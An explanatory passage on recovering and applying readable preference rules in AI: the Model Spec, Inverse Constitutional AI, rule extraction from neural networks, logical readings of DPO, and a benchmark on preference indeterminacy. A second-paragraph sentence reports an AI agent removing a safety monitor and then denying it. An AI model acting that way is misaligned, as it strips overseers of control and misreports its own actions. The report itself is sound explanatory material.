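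The new Spec gives a different answer for the moment of decision. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against models that follow instructions only literally, and equally against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but shouldn't treat its guess about her later opinion as her decision. This is also sensible advice for the travel program on the day of the strike. It should tell the traveller and her employer that the rule now costs more than it saves, and let them decide whether to make an exception.

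A hard rule in the Model Spec is less secure than a constraint in the Sudoku program, because the solver cannot produce an invalid explanation, whereas a language model has only learned to comply. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A designer can enforce a rule outside the model when a separate program can check the action, such as deleting a file or making a payment, but no such program can reliably recognise a misleading answer.

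Mowshowitz finds the new version similar in practice to the old one. The main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. The Choice Perceptron had the same problem with its Sudoku questions. An example is informative only if people who accept the rules could still disagree about the answer. With five values that often conflict, those are the cases in which OpenAI would have to decide which value takes priority.

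## Extracting readable rules from a learned model, and applying them

A traveller can read and dispute the three weights that a program fitted to her choices, because each belongs to an attribute she can name. A neural network trained on the same choices might predict them just as well, but she could not interpret its weights. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to recover readable rules, either directly from the choices or from a model trained on them.

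### What recovered rules are for

A company that collects 100,000 comparisons between chatbot answers doesn't know why people chose as they did. If many picked an answer because it was longer, a chatbot trained on the data will ramble. The company could catch this before training if it could turn the comparisons into a short list of principles.

As with declared rules, people can contest recovered ones, such as a rule that penalises job applicants for gaps in employment. Recovered rules are also easy to reuse. Principles recovered from a few dozen comparisons can help a program label thousands more, and a user could take a personal list of principles from one chatbot to another and edit it when it is wrong.

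Rules recovered from data describe what people chose, while rules recovered from a trained model describe what the model will do. The two sets of rules differ wherever the model has learned something wrong. A developer cleaning up training data needs rules about the data, and someone auditing a system already in use needs rules about the model.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, written principles produce comparisons. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run the process backwards. They start from comparisons between texts and look for a list of at most n principles in plain English that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. Their method has five steps:

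1. **Propose.** A language model sees two texts and the choice somebody made between them, and suggests principles that would explain it, such as choosing the more polite text. It does this separately for each comparison.
2. **Cluster.** Many suggestions are nearly identical, so the program converts each one into an embedding and groups those that are close together.
3. **Remove duplicates.** The program keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
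4. **Test.** For every remaining principle and every comparison, a language model decides which text the principle favours, or that it is irrelevant. The program checks these votes against the real choices.
5. **Filter.** The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that apply to less than 10 percent of them. It sorts the rest by the number of correct votes minus the number of wrong ones and keeps the top n.

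The sorting rule favours broad principles over accurate ones. Findeis and colleagues tested some suspicious principles on PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. The principle of choosing an overly long answer applied to 97 percent of the comparisons and matched the person's choice in 58 percent of those. The principle of choosing an answer with a numbered list matched more often, in 72 percent of cases, but applied to only 18 percent of the comparisons. In every 100 comparisons, the first principle is right about 15 more times than it is wrong, and the second only about 8, so the first ranks higher. Hardly anyone would write down a preference for overly long answers, but a chatbot trained on these choices might well learn it.

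Testing whether the extracted lists work is hard because a good language model already agrees with most people's choices without any principles. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every choice in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human-labelled comparisons. They extracted principles from 65 reversed comparisons and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 27 percent of the reversed choices without the principles and 66 percent with them. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same list. Testing and filtering, the last two steps of the method, mattered most. Lists produced without them also did no better than chance on the reversed choices.

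They also made a list of three principles for each of two users, from 9 and 12 comparisons. Each list improved predictions for its own user but transferred poorly to the other. With so little data, they had to test the lists on the same comparisons they had extracted them from, so the result doesn't show that a list would predict a user's next choice.

Even a list that predicts people's choices well may not reflect their reasons. Someone who keeps choosing long answers may want complete ones, which are usually longer. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several lists may fit the same data equally well, and warn that somebody could pick whichever one makes a demographic group look bad.

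*RLBFF* (2025) relies less on guesswork because it extracts principles from comments that people wrote about the answers. Each principle must be supported by a passage in the comment, because early checks showed that the language model often invented principles otherwise. Three volunteers then checked 126 principles each against the comments. A stated reason is better evidence than a guess, although people can be wrong about their own reasons.

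### A list of principles is not yet a decision rule

Suppose this method produces three principles for the traveller, which are to choose the cheaper trip, the train and the morning departure. She now has to decide between a cheap evening flight and an expensive morning train. The list doesn't settle the matter, because the answer depends on how the principles combine:

| How the principles combine | Preferred trip |
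|---|---|
| Majority vote | Expensive morning train, by two votes to one |
| Priority order, with price first | Cheap evening flight |
| Each principle holds only when all else is equal | Undecided |

The formal languages for declared preferences all specify this step. A lexicographic order sets which attribute comes first, and a CP-net orders such a pair only if a sequence of flips connects the two trips, and none does here. Majority vote also leaves six of the 28 pairs of trips tied, and with other principles it can produce cycles, as it did for the three routes under different traffic patterns.

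*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the missing step matters for lists extracted from real data. It divides the work into three roles. A *discoverer* proposes principles. For each comparison, an *annotator* decides whether each principle applies and, if so, which answer it favours. An *executor* turns the principles into a final choice. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the executor is a language model that reads the whole list and picks an answer, and nobody can see how it resolves conflicts between principles.

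The experiments used six language models on each of three datasets, AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. The last is a collection of choices by visitors to a public website. For every combination of model and dataset, the researchers selected 30 principles and gave them to several executors. The priority vote follows whichever applicable principle was most accurate on the training data. The decision tree and the group of trees learn from the training data how to combine the votes. The table shows average results on new comparisons, first with the original principles and then with refined ones.

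| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with the language model, original | Agreement with the language model, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |
| Group of trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |

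With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote disagreed on more than a quarter of the comparisons. The averages imply that both were right in 49 percent of cases and both wrong in 24 percent. The language model alone was right in 15 percent, and the majority vote alone in 11 percent. If the language model were just a more careful vote counter, the majority vote would almost never be right when the language model was wrong. Clifford and colleagues conclude that the language model adds preferences of its own, so part of its accuracy doesn't come from the list of principles.

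Some of the gap in accuracy apparently arose because the selection of principles overfitted the training data. The researchers had selected the 30 principles that made the majority vote most accurate on that data, where it beat the language model by 69.5 to 66.4 percent. On new comparisons, the majority vote's accuracy fell by almost nine points and the language model's by only two.

The decision tree did worst, perhaps because a tree must be very large to count votes. It checks one principle at a time, and Clifford and colleagues prove that it needs at least 32,768 endpoints to reproduce a majority vote over 31 principles exactly. It needs only 63 to reproduce a priority order over the same principles. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to look like a priority order, whether or not people choose by one.

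To refine the principles, the researchers discarded weak candidates early and had a language model rewrite mediocre ones after seeing cases where they had worked and failed. The majority vote's accuracy then came within a point of the language model's. Once the principles are clear enough, anyone who wants a rule they can inspect can therefore count votes and lose almost no accuracy.

Refinement did little to make different language models apply a principle in the same way. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured only about 73 percent of the time. A single model asked twice agreed with itself about 81 percent of the time. The meaning of a principle such as "choose the more engaging answer" therefore depends somewhat on the model applying it, so an auditor who reports a list of principles should also report which model applied them. Rules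 about trips don't have this problem because they use terms with agreed meanings, such as "train".

### Explaining a neural network with a logic program

Logic programs can state both the rules and how they combine. In answer set programming, a *weak constraint* adds a penalty to every option that meets some condition. Each constraint has a priority level. Penalties on the same level add up, as in a weighted sum, and lower levels matter only when options tie on all higher levels, as in a lexicographic order.

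*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) uses weak constraints to describe what a neural network has learned about someone's taste in food. The researchers asked 54 people to sort 21 recipes each from a popular Italian website, in three overlapping groups. This let them mark a pair as uncertain when the groups didn't give a clear order, and produced 210 labelled pairs per person. They trained a small network for each person, and the networks averaged 83 percent accuracy on pairs held back from training.

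The researchers then set the people's answers aside and questioned the network. They sampled pairs of recipes, recorded which recipe the network ranked higher, and gave these verdicts to ILASP, a program that searches for a short set of weak constraints that reproduces as many of them as possible. In one example, it found five constraints. In order of importance, they are:

1. In first courses, less dairy is better.
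2. Less stewing is better.
3. A more difficult recipe is better.
4. More meat is better.
5. More vegetables are better.

Anyone can read this list and object to it. Taken literally, the first constraint ranks a pasta dish with a little cheese below a main course full of cheese, because it penalizes only first courses. The person may never have meant that, and it would not have been visible in a list of numbers.

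*Fidelity* is the share of new pairs on which the constraints and the network agree. When ILASP described the network's behaviour in general, fidelity was between 65 and 74 percent, so an auditor using even the best description would mispredict the network on about one pair in four.

Local explanations were more faithful. For each one, the researchers took a pair of recipes, altered their features slightly in many ways, and had ILASP explain the network's predictions for the altered pairs. With moderate changes, fidelity was between 80 and 94 percent. With tiny changes it reached 98 percent, but the network's prediction was then the same for nearly every altered pair, so a single constraint could reproduce the results. ILASP found no constraints for 5 to 10 percent of the pairs, and the fidelity averages exclude these pairs. A local explanation could help someone understand why the program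 ranked one dish above another, but it may not hold for another pair.

Speed was the main practical obstacle. A general explanation based on 190 pairs took more than six hours. Dropping less informative features cut this to under two hours. Replacing the features with a few principal components cut it to a minute or less, but the resulting explanations averaged fewer than two constraints. When the researchers rebuilt each general explanation using the person's own ratings of the same ingredients and cooking methods, the two versions agreed on only 50 to 71 percent of pairs, depending on the set-up. All these results come from the ten people whose networks were most accurate, so they may overstate how well the method works.

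Fossemò and colleagues also ran ILASP directly on people's answers, without a network in between. The constraints it learned predicted 77.5 percent of the remaining answers correctly, though finding them took about 43 hours per person. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different pairs, but they suggest that someone with the original answers may do better to learn rules from them and use those. The explanation is then the program itself, so the two can't differ. Explaining a network makes more sense for an outside auditor who can query a system but has no access to its training data.

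A designer can also build readable parts into the network from the start. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), a reward model represents answers by qualities that people can name, such as helpfulness and correctness. Labelling every quality in every comparison would cost too much, so the program selects the labels expected to be most informative. The first question for the traveller was chosen on the same principle. Building in readable parts requires control over the training, which an outside auditor doesn't have.

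### A logical reading of direct preference optimization

A training method contains rules of its own, regardless of the data. Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, translate DPO and similar methods into logical formulas. They treat "the model accepts this answer" as a statement whose probability of being true is the probability the model assigns to the answer. The formula behind several of these methods is that if the model accepts the rejected answer in a pair, it should also accept the chosen one.

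Suppose a model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.6 and the rejected answer 0.5. Real probabilities of whole texts are far smaller, but these are easier to follow. If we treat the two statements as independent, there are four cases:

| The model accepts | Probability | Does the formula hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers | 0.3 | Yes |
| Only the chosen answer | 0.3 | Yes |
| Only the rejected answer | 0.2 | No |
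| Neither | 0.2 | Yes |

The formula holds with probability 0.8, and a training program could use −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 as the loss. Existing methods use the same formula but count the cases differently. ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, counts only the cases in which the model accepts exactly one answer. This gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 and a loss of 0.51. CPO, another relative, ignores the case in which the model accepts neither answer and counts the case in which it accepts both as evidence for and against the formula. This gives the Bradley–Terry probability with the two answers' probabilities as strengths, 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55, and a loss of 0.61.

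CPO and DPO both ignore the case in which the model accepts neither answer, which helps explain why training can make both answers less likely. DPO's formula also involves the reference model and amounts to two rules:

- If the reference model accepts the chosen answer and the trained model accepts the rejected one, the trained model should accept the chosen one too.
- If the reference model accepts the chosen answer but not the rejected one, the trained model should not accept the rejected one.

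Both rules sound sensible, but Richardson and colleagues find it harder to justify from first principles which cases DPO counts. As with the traveller's three principles, the readable part leaves out something that affects the result.

Researchers can also translate in the other direction, writing a formula and deriving a new training method from it. DPO involves four statements, one for each pairing of answer and model. Each can be true or false, which makes 16 cases. A method can count each case for the formula, against it, both or neither, which allows 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible methods. Richardson and colleagues tried four new ones on a very small language model, using another model as the judge. The best won 52 percent of its comparisons with CPO, and the other three lost more often than they won. These results are weak, but they show that the approach can produce methods that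 work.

These formulas hold for any set of comparisons, so we still need the data to find out whether people rejected answers for being rude or for being short.

### When the preferences leave the question open

The traveller's rules leave six pairs of trips unranked. If an assistant booking for her has to choose within one of those pairs, it should notice that she hasn't told it enough to decide. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether language models notice such gaps, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, which has downloadable weights.

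The benchmark pairs questions that can be answered from the given preferences with similar ones that can't. The questions ask for an item's place in a ranking, which of two items a person prefers, or how many people prefer one item to another. On an unanswerable question, a model gets credit only if it indicates that the answer can't be determined. All four models did much worse on the unanswerable questions than on the answerable ones.

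Comparisons between bundles show the problem most clearly. Suppose the traveller ranks four trips A, B, C and D, from best to worst, and can have either A and D or B and C. Her ranking doesn't settle this, because the first bundle contains both the best trip and the worst. When asked such questions about complete rankings of 50 items, GPT-5.2 recognised that the answer was open 17 percent of the time, and the other three models never did. In nearly all other cases, the models chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. Nobody had given them this lexicographic rule.

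A person might make the same assumption, and it will often be right. But it rarely appeared in the models' answers, so a traveller wouldn't know to correct it. When Hosseini and colleagues also accepted answers that stated the assumption, no model scored above 23 percent.

The models failed in different ways when they received a list of separate comparisons instead of a ranking. Determining whether a is better than b then requires finding a chain of comparisons that connects them, much like a sequence of flips in a CP-net. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always named a winner even when no chain existed, sometimes by assuming the user had made a typo. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b often stopped searching too early and declared connected items incomparable.

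When "not enough information" was one of the answer choices, all four models recognised unconnected pairs almost perfectly. This mainly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the other two had already done well on such pairs. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 then chose "not enough information" too often, and its accuracy on connected pairs in the largest lists fell from 100 to 33 percent.

Hosseini and colleagues also gave the models complete preferences and asked for something that might not exist, such as a way to pair members of two groups so that no two people would be at least as happy with each other as with their assigned partners. Letting the models write and run programs helped a good deal with these problems, at least for small groups. It didn't help at all on the open bundle questions, because the models wrote their assumption into the program.

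All four models date from 2025. The benchmark doesn't cover the much stronger models that their developers had released by December 2026, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The newer models probably make fewer of the mistakes that come from searching long lists, such as missing a chain, but they may still make unstated assumptions, since the older models did so even when the calculation was easy.

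Fast, exact methods exist for every question in the benchmark, so a designer can use a separate program instead of the language model to check whether the traveller's stated preferences settle a choice. If they don't, the assistant can ask her, or at least tell her what it has assumed.
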